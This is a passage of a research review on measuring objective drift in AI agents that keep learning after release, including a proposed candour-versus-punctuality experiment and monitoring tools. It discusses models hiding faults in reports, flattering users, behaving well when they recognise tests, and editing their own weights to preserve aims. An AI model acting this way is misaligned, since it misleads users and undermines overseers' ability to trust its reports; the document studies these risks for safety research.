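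*SafeAnchor* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing most defences against only one adaptation, and argues that damage can build up as a model is adapted to a series of subjects. Continual-learning methods may not prevent this, because they mainly try to preserve skill at earlier tasks, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* notes. The order of training may also matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when task training came first. Its own experiment extends this to all six orders of three tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

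*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) separates the effects of further training on values from its effects on refusals particularly well. It tests whether a model keeps its values better if developers build its character into the training text at the start of pretraining. Models with and without this early training all went through later safety training, then trained on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early training gave no clear protection. Scores on two tests of values also fell, but the models with early character training stayed ahead on both.

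The same updates therefore affected refusals and values differently. A developer who measured only refusals would have concluded that the early training was useless against later learning. Measuring only values might have hidden how easily the models now complied with harmful requests.

### What helps

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into three groups. Developers can replay old training examples alongside new ones, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or put new learning into separate modules. Replay addresses the problem most directly, but developers must store old data, which can raise privacy problems. Separate modules protect old behaviour well but make it harder for one task to benefit from another.

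Replay has the strongest reported results. In the chemistry experiment, mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, about 5% of the total, brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% for every model and restored most of the loss on the tests of values. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports an even larger effect in very small networks that had learned good conduct from people and were then trained with rewards only for finishing the task. Without replay, the probability of breaking a rule rose from below 0.7% to 99.9%. With full replay of the earlier lessons, a network's probability stayed at or below 0.01%.

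These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Bakman and colleagues, in which general safety data gave little protection. The likely explanation is that the data covered different situations, since Bakman and colleagues had more success with examples from the affected area. Full replay includes the situations in which the new reward favours bad conduct, whereas a general safety dataset may contain nothing about a lonely user who wants encouragement. Replay should therefore work well against forgotten refusals, because developers already have examples of them, and less well against new tendencies in situations nobody anticipated.

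Safety training can also come after self-training. Shao and colleagues briefly safety-trained the 7-billion-parameter base model after Absolute-Zero, and its share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before Absolute-Zero. This recovered most of the loss, but the gain was only 13 requests out of 400, and the model was not very safe to begin with.

For a model that keeps learning, one round of repair would not be enough. Subramani and colleagues propose daily character training, which would repeat the repair, but they do not report a test of it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which trains models on a written constitution and then rewards them for breaking its rules, says it is unclear whether character training survives further reinforcement learning. The live-training cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe runs often enough to make daily repair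 practical, but it has no character-training step. To test whether the repairs keep up with the drift, researchers could compare an agent that receives character training every day with an otherwise identical agent that does not.

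## How should an experiment on drift in a learning agent be designed?

Most experiments so far lack at least one thing a test of objective drift needs, such as a control that also learns, repeated training runs, or a measure of what the agent favours rather than what it refuses. The protocol below extends the choice between candour and punctuality proposed earlier for majority voting. It tests whether a coding assistant that learns from users who slightly prefer punctual work comes to favour punctuality over candour in settings where nobody trained it.

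### The agent, the tasks and the update rule

The agent is an open coding model of about 8 billion parameters that can edit files and run tests. Before learning begins, the experimenters give it 400 choices between reporting a minor fault, which delays the work, and delivering on time without mentioning it. They adjust the scenarios until the agent reports the fault about 60% of the time, because a rate near 0% or 100% would leave little room for change in one direction. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had this problem when retraining small models on medical advice. In one comparison, 97% of the control model's replies already had the top score.

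*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) defines an instance as a single problem, a variant as a modified version of the environment, and a schedule as the full ordered sequence. The schedule in this experiment has six variants, each a different kind of software project with 1,000 instances. The weights update after every 20 instances, for a total of 300 updates. Each instance contains a minor fault and a deadline that the agent will miss if it reports the fault. Simulated users approve of 75% of on-time deliveries that don't mention the fault and 55% of late ones that report it.

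Under the flattery model's equation, this 20-point gap would raise the rate of unmentioned faults from 40% to 90% in about 75 updates, and a 5-point gap would take about 300. Real updates will change the rate at a different speed, so a pilot run should determine the experiment's length. The experimenters also need to fix and publish the algorithm, the learning rate, and the strength of any KL penalty. The release checkpoint should stay the reference model throughout, since a moving reference would loosen the penalty's limit on drift.

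### The controls

Every copy in the experiment starts from the same checkpoint.

| Copy | What it learns from | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | Its own work, rated by users who prefer punctuality | – |
| Neutral control | Its own work, rated by users who approve of 65% of both kinds | The effect of the users' preference |
| Frozen control | Nothing | Noise and changes in the test equipment |
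| Recorded-data copy | Replies the release checkpoint wrote, with the learning agent's kind of ratings | The effect of learning from its own changing behaviour |

The neutral control matters because almost any training changes a model. When Kaplan trained models only on correct medical advice, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. But neutral data can also cause harm, as the animal-breeding experiment by Bakman and colleagues showed, so the results should include the neutral control's own drift.

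The experimenters test the frozen control twice at every checkpoint, which gives it a use beyond that of the paired agents in SEABench. Its true drift is zero, so any difference between the two readings is noise. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, two readings of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases. Moving an unchanged model to another server instance also shifted readings by up to about 3 points, so all copies should run on the same instance.

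### Testing the checkpoints

The experimenters save the weights every 10 updates and test every fifth saved copy. They load the copy with learning switched off, clear its conversation and notes, test it, and discard it. The original then resumes training from where it stopped. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies this way so that the tests can't affect learning. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) adds an easy safeguard, a digital fingerprint that confirms which weights each stage started from.

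The extra saved copies help to establish when a change occurred. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. An experiment that stopped when the task reward levelled off would have missed this change.

Results can also depend on which checkpoints the experimenters compare. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained driving planners, which choose a car's path, on seven groups of traffic scenes in turn. They measured skill rather than objectives, but the choice of checkpoints matters for both. A standard measure of forgetting compares the final score on each group with the score just after the planner learned that group. Across 12 runs of one planner, this measure showed a change of only −0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet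 the final planners scored 0.135 below the one originally deployed. The measure excludes most of this loss, which happened while the planner was learning each group, before the first of the two scores was taken.

For the other planner, training on one group of scenes badly damaged driving on the rest. The next update, if there was one, largely undid the damage. The final score could therefore be good or terrible depending on where that group fell in the schedule. The drift experiment should report the average and worst scores across checkpoints as well as the final score.

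### Drift scores

Let *b*(*t*) be the share of choices that favour candour after *t* updates, with subscripts *L*, *N* and *F* for the learning agent, the neutral control and the frozen control:

Drift from the start = *b*_L(*t*) − *b*_L(0)

Drift relative to the frozen control = *b*_L(*t*) − *b*_F(*t*)

Drift relative to the neutral control = *b*_L(*t*) − *b*_N(*t*)

The last two formulas need no correction for starting levels, because all the copies begin as the same model. Say the agent starts at 60%, and after 300 updates the learning agent scores 44%, the neutral control 56% and the frozen control 61%. Drift is −16 points from the start, −17 relative to the frozen control and −12 relative to the neutral control. The users' preference therefore accounts for about 12 points of the drop, and training on these tasks would have lowered the score by about 5 points without it.

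These scores should stay separate for each setting and each tendency. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a combined score over seven tendencies fell by only 2.6 points after harmful training, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

### Changed objectives and changed skill

A drop in candour could mean that the agent has become worse at finding faults. To rule this out, the experimenters describe the fault in the prompt for each choice, so the agent doesn't have to find it. They also order every copy to take each option in turn, and they keep a scenario only if all copies can carry out both options almost every time. Raghavan and colleagues show why this check is needed. Their best robot policy completed 81% of its original tasks at the end of training. When a reworded instruction asked for a different goal, the policy achieved the new goal alone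 22% of the time and completed the original one 45% of the time. It may have ignored the instruction or been unable to do the new task.

Short, self-contained prompts also rule out two memory failures that *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes in long tasks. An agent may lose its goal, or it may keep the goal but lose track of which object it concerns.

Four further tests deal with other explanations:

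1. *Unfamiliar settings.* The agent makes the same kind of choice in a hospital and on a building site, in several wordings. Some tests require it to act, for instance by sending or withholding a report.
2. *A plain wish.* The user says that a complete list of faults matters more than the deadline, to check whether only the agent's belief about users has changed.
3. *No reward.* The prompt says that nobody will rate the work, and the interface has no rating form. If the agent is candid only here, it may have come to favour approval rather than punctuality.
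4. *Further training.* The learning agent and the neutral control both receive another 100 neutral updates. If the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 9, three-quarters of the drift has survived.

The fourth test follows *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which argues that a single higher score shows learning only if the gain persists through delay and interference. There is no accepted threshold for how much must persist, so the experimenters should choose one in advance. Drift that fades under later training may still have been a real change of objective while it lasted.

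If the model can reason before answering, it should take every test with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, it gave the aligned answer on self-interest 1.2 points less often than a model trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. In a separate test, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the difference from 21 points to 5. A tendency that disappears when the agent reasons briefly is unlikely to be its objective, but it could still cause harm wherever an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

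### How many prompts?

Researchers usually design a test to have 80% power at 5% significance. This means that it will detect a real change of the stated size four times out of five, and will report a change where there is none one time in twenty. If a behaviour goes from rate *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent trials needed at each checkpoint is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

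The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracketed sum is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,300.

| Change in the behaviour | Trials per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,050 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 |

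These figures assume independent trials, but six rewordings of one question are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the number of trials needed from 2,300 to 6,900. Adding new questions is therefore more useful than rewording existing ones.

Researchers who find no drift should also report how much drift their data can rule out. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice, that range was 3 points either way with reasoning on. For some other comparisons, it was too wide to rule out a drift of 5 points.

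### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Testing a trained model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show what would have happened if the training had gone slightly differently. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of any new weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

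The choice of seed can decide a study's conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model on 720 completions, scored from 0 to 10. With one seed, Llama 3.1 70B trained on insecure code scored 0.99 points worse than its secure-code counterpart, which was not significant. With the other seed, it scored 2.06 points worse, which was highly significant. Only 2 of their 12 open models showed the effect with both seeds.

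Suppose that a bad behaviour ends at 2% on average, but that the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard error, the typical error in the estimated average, is then:

| Training runs | Trials per run | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 230 | 2,300 | 0.43 |
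| 10 | 2,300 | 23,000 | 0.33 |

Collecting ten times as many trials from a single run barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 2,300 trials over ten runs reduces it by more than half.

Task order may matter more than the seed. Li and colleagues ranked four training methods by final score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings from two seeds agreed at 0.95 for one planner and 0.84 for the other. When the scenes came in reverse order, agreement with the original ranking fell to 0.41 and −0.03.

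If runs in the candour experiment differ with a standard deviation of 5 points and each checkpoint is tested on 400 choices, detecting a 10-point difference between the learning agent and the neutral control takes about six runs of each. Three task orders with two seeds each would provide those six runs. One order should not be the reverse of another, because that would leave the same group in the middle. With six runs of the recorded-data copy, the laboratory would train 18 models in total.

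### Keeping the tests out of the training

Testing a disposable copy stops the agent from learning directly from a test, but testing can still affect its training. Test prompts may end up in the logs that supply later training data, and the developer may use test scores to choose between checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints all had a true candour rate of 60% and each were tested on 400 choices, the best would score about 65% by chance. Repeatedly continuing training from the top scorer may also select for whatever helps a model pass the test, as in the population-based training described by Krueger and colleagues.

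Experimenters can check for leaked tests by writing two sets from the same specification, using one during the run and keeping the other sealed until the end. If the agent looks more candid on the exposed set than on the sealed one, the exposed tests have probably leaked.

Sealed tests may still look like tests. Two judge models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test rather than a real user, and gave them about 6 out of 7. Among the questions about self-interest, drift was no larger or smaller on the most test-like ones than on the others. This is mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but it provides little evidence about an agent that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test. Planting some of the choices inside ordinary coding work would make them harder to recognise as tests.

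### Judges that err or drift

Choices between A and B need no judge, but written reports do. Kaplan argues that a judge model need not be more capable than the model it rates, because its errors cancel if they are the same before and after training. This is nearly right. Let *s* be the share of bad replies that the judge catches, *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, and *p* the true rate of bad replies:

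Measured rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

When *p* changes, the false alarms cancel and the measured change is only (*s* − *f*) times the real one. Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones, so a 10-point rise would have appeared as 7.7 points. When the behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly increase the number of trials needed. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 1%, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 4,500 trials, compared with 2,300 for a judge that makes no errors.

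The judge's errors stop cancelling if the agent's style changes in a way that affects the judge. Suppose 10% of reports hide a fault both before and after training, but training makes the reports more polished and the judge's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. The measured rate of hidden faults then falls from 9% to 7%, and the agent appears to have improved. Learning from user approval could easily have this effect, because users also like polished reports.

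The judge can also change if its provider updates it. The experimenters should therefore use an open judge model with fixed weights, store every reply, and rescore the release checkpoint's replies alongside each new batch, in random order and without checkpoint labels. People should also check a sample from every checkpoint, because a consistent judge can still be wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it rated the same completions again, but it agreed only moderately with a second judge.

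### Internal measurements

Readings of a model's internal activity can reveal changes that don't appear in its answers. In Kaplan's experiment, a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its fully harmful level at a dose where answers with reasoning showed no change. However, training on correct advice alone had moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. Two training runs with different seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

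General measures of change are even harder to interpret. With one of the methods in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, internal drift on mathematics prompts grew from 46% after one round of training to 97% after seven, yet the model still predicted the mathematics text better than it had before training. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a Llama model's KL divergence from the original model, which was 0.49 and 0.66 after the first two tasks, then 3.80 after a third that involved numerical reasoning. A large shift may therefore reflect the task more than any change in values.

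Internal readings are most useful for choosing which saved checkpoints to run through a full set of behavioural tests. The readings need the same comparison with the neutral control.

### The Goal Drift Index

A single number that worked on any model would make much of this protocol unnecessary. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose one for systems that improve themselves. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its original answer to the same task:

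*GDI* = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical

The semantic part measures the distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The distributional part measures how recent embeddings have moved as a whole. The structural part compares features such as length, number of lines and the presence of lists or code blocks, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human labels of drift on a small calibration set and treat an index above 0.44 as a warning.

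None of the index's four parts measures the agent's choices or goals, so the index can rise far more when an agent changes its formatting than when it lies. Suppose a coding assistant used to write "The change is complete and 3 tests failed." If it now gives the same facts in a report that is twice as long, with a list and a code block, each of these structural features changes by the maximum amount, which alone adds 0.21 to the index. If it instead writes "The change is complete and 0 tests failed" when three did fail, the structure is identical and one word in eight has changed. The lexical part then adds about 0.015, and the semantic part adds about 0.01 if the embeddings have a similarity of 0.95.

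Even an unchanged model would not score zero on the index. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeated answers from the same model could all be different at an ordinary sampling setting. The index also rises when a model improves, because better answers must differ from worse ones.

Sahoo and colleagues' results show that the index can stay low while the model violates their written constraints. On questions about truthfulness, they counted 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, while the average index was 0.354, well below the warning level. They describe no weight updates, and each cycle gives Qwen3-8B a prompt based on the faults in its last answer, so the experiment could not have shown objective drift. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of calibration tasks (6 and 18) and for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and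 91.5%).

Changes in wording and format are therefore very weak evidence about objectives. The index might be an easy way to flag when a proper test is needed, provided a null test sets its baseline. The design is also right to measure drift from the original model rather than from the previous cycle, and to check explicit constraints separately.

### Sandboxes and forecasts

The candour experiment follows one agent under one kind of pressure. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to map the whole range of behaviour a learning system could develop, and to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change. They propose two tools for this.

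A trajectory sandbox runs many copies of the system through long series of sessions. Evaluators may write the inputs, use simulated users who react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback may come from rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and measures the system's capabilities and propensities. *SCLATE* (2026) provides some of the necessary infrastructure, such as a way to carry an agent's state across restarts of its software container.

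A predictive monitor then learns from these records. Each training example combines the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour the sandbox later measured. After release, the monitor would forecast how a copy will behave after its next interactions, with a stated uncertainty, and would raise a flag when a trajectory became hard to predict or looked like deliberate manipulation. The candour experiment could test this on a small scale by forecasting each run's final score from its first 150 updates. The forecast would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the score will not change after those updates.

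Some evidence suggests that such forecasts are possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. However, the study used a single round of training on fixed data, with no users reacting to the model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, one of which is sensitivity to small differences. If two copies of an agent start 0.01 percentage points apart and the gap doubles every 10 updates, they will be 10 points apart after 100 updates. Measuring the starting state 100 times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 66 updates. Researchers can demonstrate this sensitivity with one pair of diverging runs, but they cannot rule it out everywhere, however many pairs stay close.

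The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, known as attractors. The majority-voting model described earlier has two, always refusing and never refusing. Sandbox runs that all start with 60% refusals would never reveal the never-refusing state. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss by chance. If 5% of deployments end badly, there is an almost three in four chance that six runs will include no bad outcome, and 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker can make bad outcomes more likely by searching for inputs that lead to them.

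*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for alternative end states by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset, and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar training loss. This is weak evidence against multiple end states in that case, and it has little bearing on agents whose users react to them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that both obstacles may be avoidable, and that developers should favour learning methods that evaluators can predict. They suggest four directions:

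- *Contractive updates* shrink the differences between copies. If each update removes a tenth of the gap, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates.
- *Built-in motives* could be chosen for their effect on predictability. Curiosity makes a system more sensitive to small differences but takes it into more of its possible states. A drive to avoid surprise is steadying, but might trap it in a bad state.
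- *Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.
- *Circuit breakers* pause learning or restore an earlier state when a monitor loses track.

In the flattery model, a KL penalty towards a fixed release checkpoint eventually shrinks the differences between runs, because they all have the same optimum. Both this penalty and gated adaptation also hold back useful learning. A circuit breaker works only if the monitor detects the problem.

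Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles, but argue that only experiments on existing systems can settle the question. They also argue that ordinary output filters may not be enough, because a filter may miss a newly learned tendency or catch it too late. They acknowledge that adopting these designs would be voluntary, and that market pressure will not persuade all developers to do so.

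## Will future agents learn in the way these testbeds do?

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind measures how one small model changes under one training method. It may reveal little about a future agent that learns in another way, for example only by writing notes. Researchers disagree about the way capable agents will learn, and therefore about which testbeds resemble them.

### The case for notes and long contexts

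In *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), HunterJay expects frozen models with good notes to do nearly everything people want from an agent that learns on the job. After each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation it can look up. Suppose the window holds 1 million tokens, each task needs half of it, and the model does ten tasks a day. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit and compress the files.

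On this view, people need lasting changes in the brain because human working memory holds only about ten items. A model with a context window that holds several books may not need such changes. Customised weights also have a drawback, since a company might have to retrain them whenever a new model came out. HunterJay thinks notes have worked poorly so far because they are hard to write well, as the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. Developers could train this skill by scoring how well later copies perform with the notes.

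*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to the whole harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools. The frozen model proposes a new version of the harness, and an evaluator accepts it only if it improves current work and preserves what worked before. If most agents learn this way, SEABench is closer to the right testbed than experiments that update weights.

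Lessons from use can still end up in the weights. HunterJay acknowledges that the distinction blurs as new models come out more often. A company that trained each hour's lessons into a copy of the model, then swapped the copy in, would be doing weight-based learning. OpenAI's goblin habit spread between generations of models through training data in a similar way, but more slowly.

### The case for changing weights

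Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks notes cannot support open-ended learning. He means learning like humanity's between 30,000 BC and today, when people invented new fields, and then further fields that built on them, without outside help. Subramani and colleagues quote a passage in which Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all and says that if they can, it will require weight updates.

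Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), and in the discussion below the post, defends this with a thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, puts several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, and asks it to extend the field. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, for these reasons:

1. The ideas depend on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication.
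2. The model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how many ideas it can work out in sequence.
3. The weights are the same on the next pass, so the model must make sense of the textbooks, and of its own notes, all over again.
4. Writing more notes therefore only makes the textbook longer. A human student makes progress because studying changes the brain.

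The disagreement is mainly about the third step. A commenter replied that a model can write down conclusions from its later layers, which its early layers can then read on the next pass. The commenter added that a good enough explanation would let the model skip the intermediate steps, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and the model could not follow those either. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail, but argued that automating AI research may not require ideas as new as linear algebra once was.

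Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. Byrnes also pointed to models' difficulties with unusual private codebases, but that observation is from March 2026, so it is weak evidence about newer models. Even if the argument is right, notes might be enough for an office assistant, but not for an agent that does original research for years. If language models cannot learn this way at all, such an agent would need a different design, and experiments on language models might not apply to it.

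### Evidence from comparing methods

In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues tested eight ways of learning on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Some changed only a prompt or a "playbook" of notes. Others changed the weights, including self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while holding it close to its own earlier outputs. The results depended on what was changing:

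| What changes | Prompts and notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject (tool use, then finance, then biology) | An evolving prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. | Self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. |
| Individual facts | An evolving prompt learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. | With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning picked up new facts without a matching loss. |
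| Faint trends in company reports | Predictions for later years got worse. | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where guessing gives about 50%. Reinforcement learning got worse. |
| A web app that the agent itself alters | A playbook raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. | Fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0%. |

The last row is not a fair comparison, because the playbook was given to a model with 32 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned model had 8 billion and imitated a stronger agent. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. This is decent evidence about small models, but it doesn't refute HunterJay, who argues that more intelligent models will write and use notes better.

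Future agents may well learn both by updating their weights and by saving information in external storage. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a Georgia Tech method that trains news into a model's weights. Synapse raised Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about invented events to 79.07%, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method, but looking up exact figures such as wind speeds in a database still worked better. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes weights as the standard place to store what a model learns, with growing use of external files that people can edit. A testbed with only one kind of storage would miss any interaction between the two. For example, an agent might write a biased note and later train on work that the note influenced.

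Behdin and colleagues argued in June 2026 that an agent should keep learning whenever its environment is too complex for it to master and it still receives a reward after release. A program that has solved checkers can stop, because further learning cannot improve its results. Most agents face changes that no one could anticipate during training. Their own actions alter the environment, outside conditions shift, new situations arise, and people change what they want the agents to do. This is a strong argument for continued learning, but not for storing what an agent learns in its weights, since it could also respond to a reward by editing its notes. A change in what people want can look like objective drift, so experimenters need a record of what the operator wanted at each point.

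### Learning inside the company

Subramani and colleagues describe a future in which both sides of the dispute are partly right. Agents with readable, bounded updates might handle most white-collar work, while the hardest problems, such as cancer research, might need agents whose weights can change without limit. Companies would mostly keep those agents in-house and share them only with highly trusted partners. The public would get frequent, thoroughly tested snapshots.

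In that case, most users would have a frozen model, but it would come from a series of learning agents whose objectives had been drifting inside the company. A suitable testbed would contain a few copies of a very capable agent, working on long research projects and learning from expert staff. A testbed in which simulated members of the public rate single replies would be a poor substitute. Testing the frozen models would not protect the company from its own internal agent.

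Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely this future is. It requires that open models offer little competition and that regulators not press companies to avoid a large gap between their internal and released systems. The researchers expect open agents with unbounded updates to appear once continual learning is widespread, which could push companies to release their own. Cursor's live training also shows that at least one company was willing to update a narrow product's weights based on public use.

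Recent releases fit part of the scenario, but they are only weak evidence that the snapshots come from a continual learner. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Google released four new versions of Gemini in recent months and that its AI systems help develop their successors. An AI system can help build the next model without continuing to learn itself.

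### How the forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Transformer collected several predictions about continual learning. With HunterJay's, they stood as follows in early December:

| Made | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no solution within the next few years | Holding, but early |
| By January 2026 | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not borne out in the models that businesses use |
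| Early 2026 | HunterJay: notes and documentation become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 | Undecided until the end of 2027 |

Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported on 2 December that the reasoning models businesses use do not learn continuously and need the same guidance repeatedly. The verdict on Douglas's forecast rests partly on this report, which also counts somewhat against HunterJay's forecast. The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, so it may overstate the problem, and a laboratory could have a better method it has not released.

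The start-up's remedy is a companion model that keeps learning how a company works and rewrites prompts before they reach a frontier model. An evaluator who tested only the frontier model would miss any drift in the companion.

Some of the most relevant recent research comes from Google, whose "sleep" method let a model learn one new language after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones, according to Search Engine Journal. The other published tests covered recall from long texts, new facts and mathematics, so they provide no information about values. In an April interview, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis still named continual learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He considers solving these problems essential to human-level AI, which he predicted in October would arrive within two to three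 years. Together, these statements imply that continual learning will be solved by about 2028 or 2029.

### How many models, how often and how much?

In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025, updated February 2026), Stephanie Chan asks how many models will be learning, how often they will update, and how large the updates will be. Chan describes two hypothetical deployments. In one, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about the company's business and updates every minute. In the other, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

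| Setting | Learning models | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues' majority-voting experiments | 5 starting models | Mostly 250 steps per run |
| The candour experiment proposed above | 18 | 300 each |
| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | One, shared by its users | A new checkpoint as often as every five hours |
| Chan's company models | 500 | About 526,000 each per year |
| Chan's personal assistants | Roughly 3 billion | Continual |

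At one update a minute, a company model would get through the candour experiment's 300 updates in five hours, and the flattery model would go from 1% to 50% in 36 hours. But real updates could be much smaller, so researchers should report both the number of updates and how far each one moves the model's behaviour.

If three billion people had personal assistants and one in a million assistants went badly wrong, about 3,000 people would have a harmful one, and an experiment with 18 models would probably not reveal the cause. Giving every assistant a 400-choice test once a month would require 1.2 trillion choices a month. Evaluators would have to test a sample and rely on automatic checks that take little compute for the rest.

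Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which can check whether a relationship between answers holds without anyone knowing the right answer. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, for example, but a self-driving car should obey the current law equally well by day and by night. A coding assistant's reporting rate might also change for good reasons, but it should not depend on whether the user seems easy to fool. Researchers had not yet applied such tests to continual learning, and Chan doubts that they would be sufficient.

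### From small models to capable ones

Small models are convenient because a laboratory can train many copies, but there is no simple rule for extrapolating their results to larger models. On forgetting, Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more, while Chan argues that their greater capacity reduces interference between old and new learning. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models exploited simulated users less in one setting and more in two others. An experiment would therefore need to compare several sizes of model from one family.

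Some kinds of learning may appear only in larger models. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so changes could not build up. If edits did build up, drift might work differently from anything in current testbeds, because the model's existing objective could influence which edits it chose, and the model might deliberately preserve its aims, including bad ones.

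Small experiments could look too alarming because many of their models had little initial safety training. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that better character training will make an assistant's values harder to override. In the flattery model, starting at 0.1% rather than 1% makes the change take almost ten times as long. Researchers could measure this protection by giving copies of one model different amounts of character training before the same deployment.

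Longer deployments have the opposite effect, since a tenfold delay makes little difference for an agent that updates every minute for a year. They also change what the agent learns from. Subramani and colleagues note that many jobs include tasks lasting weeks, which might reward planning for distant consequences. They add that an evaluator can invent a large set of memories but would struggle to reproduce months of connected events. A few long runs with real continuity would therefore usefully supplement many short ones.

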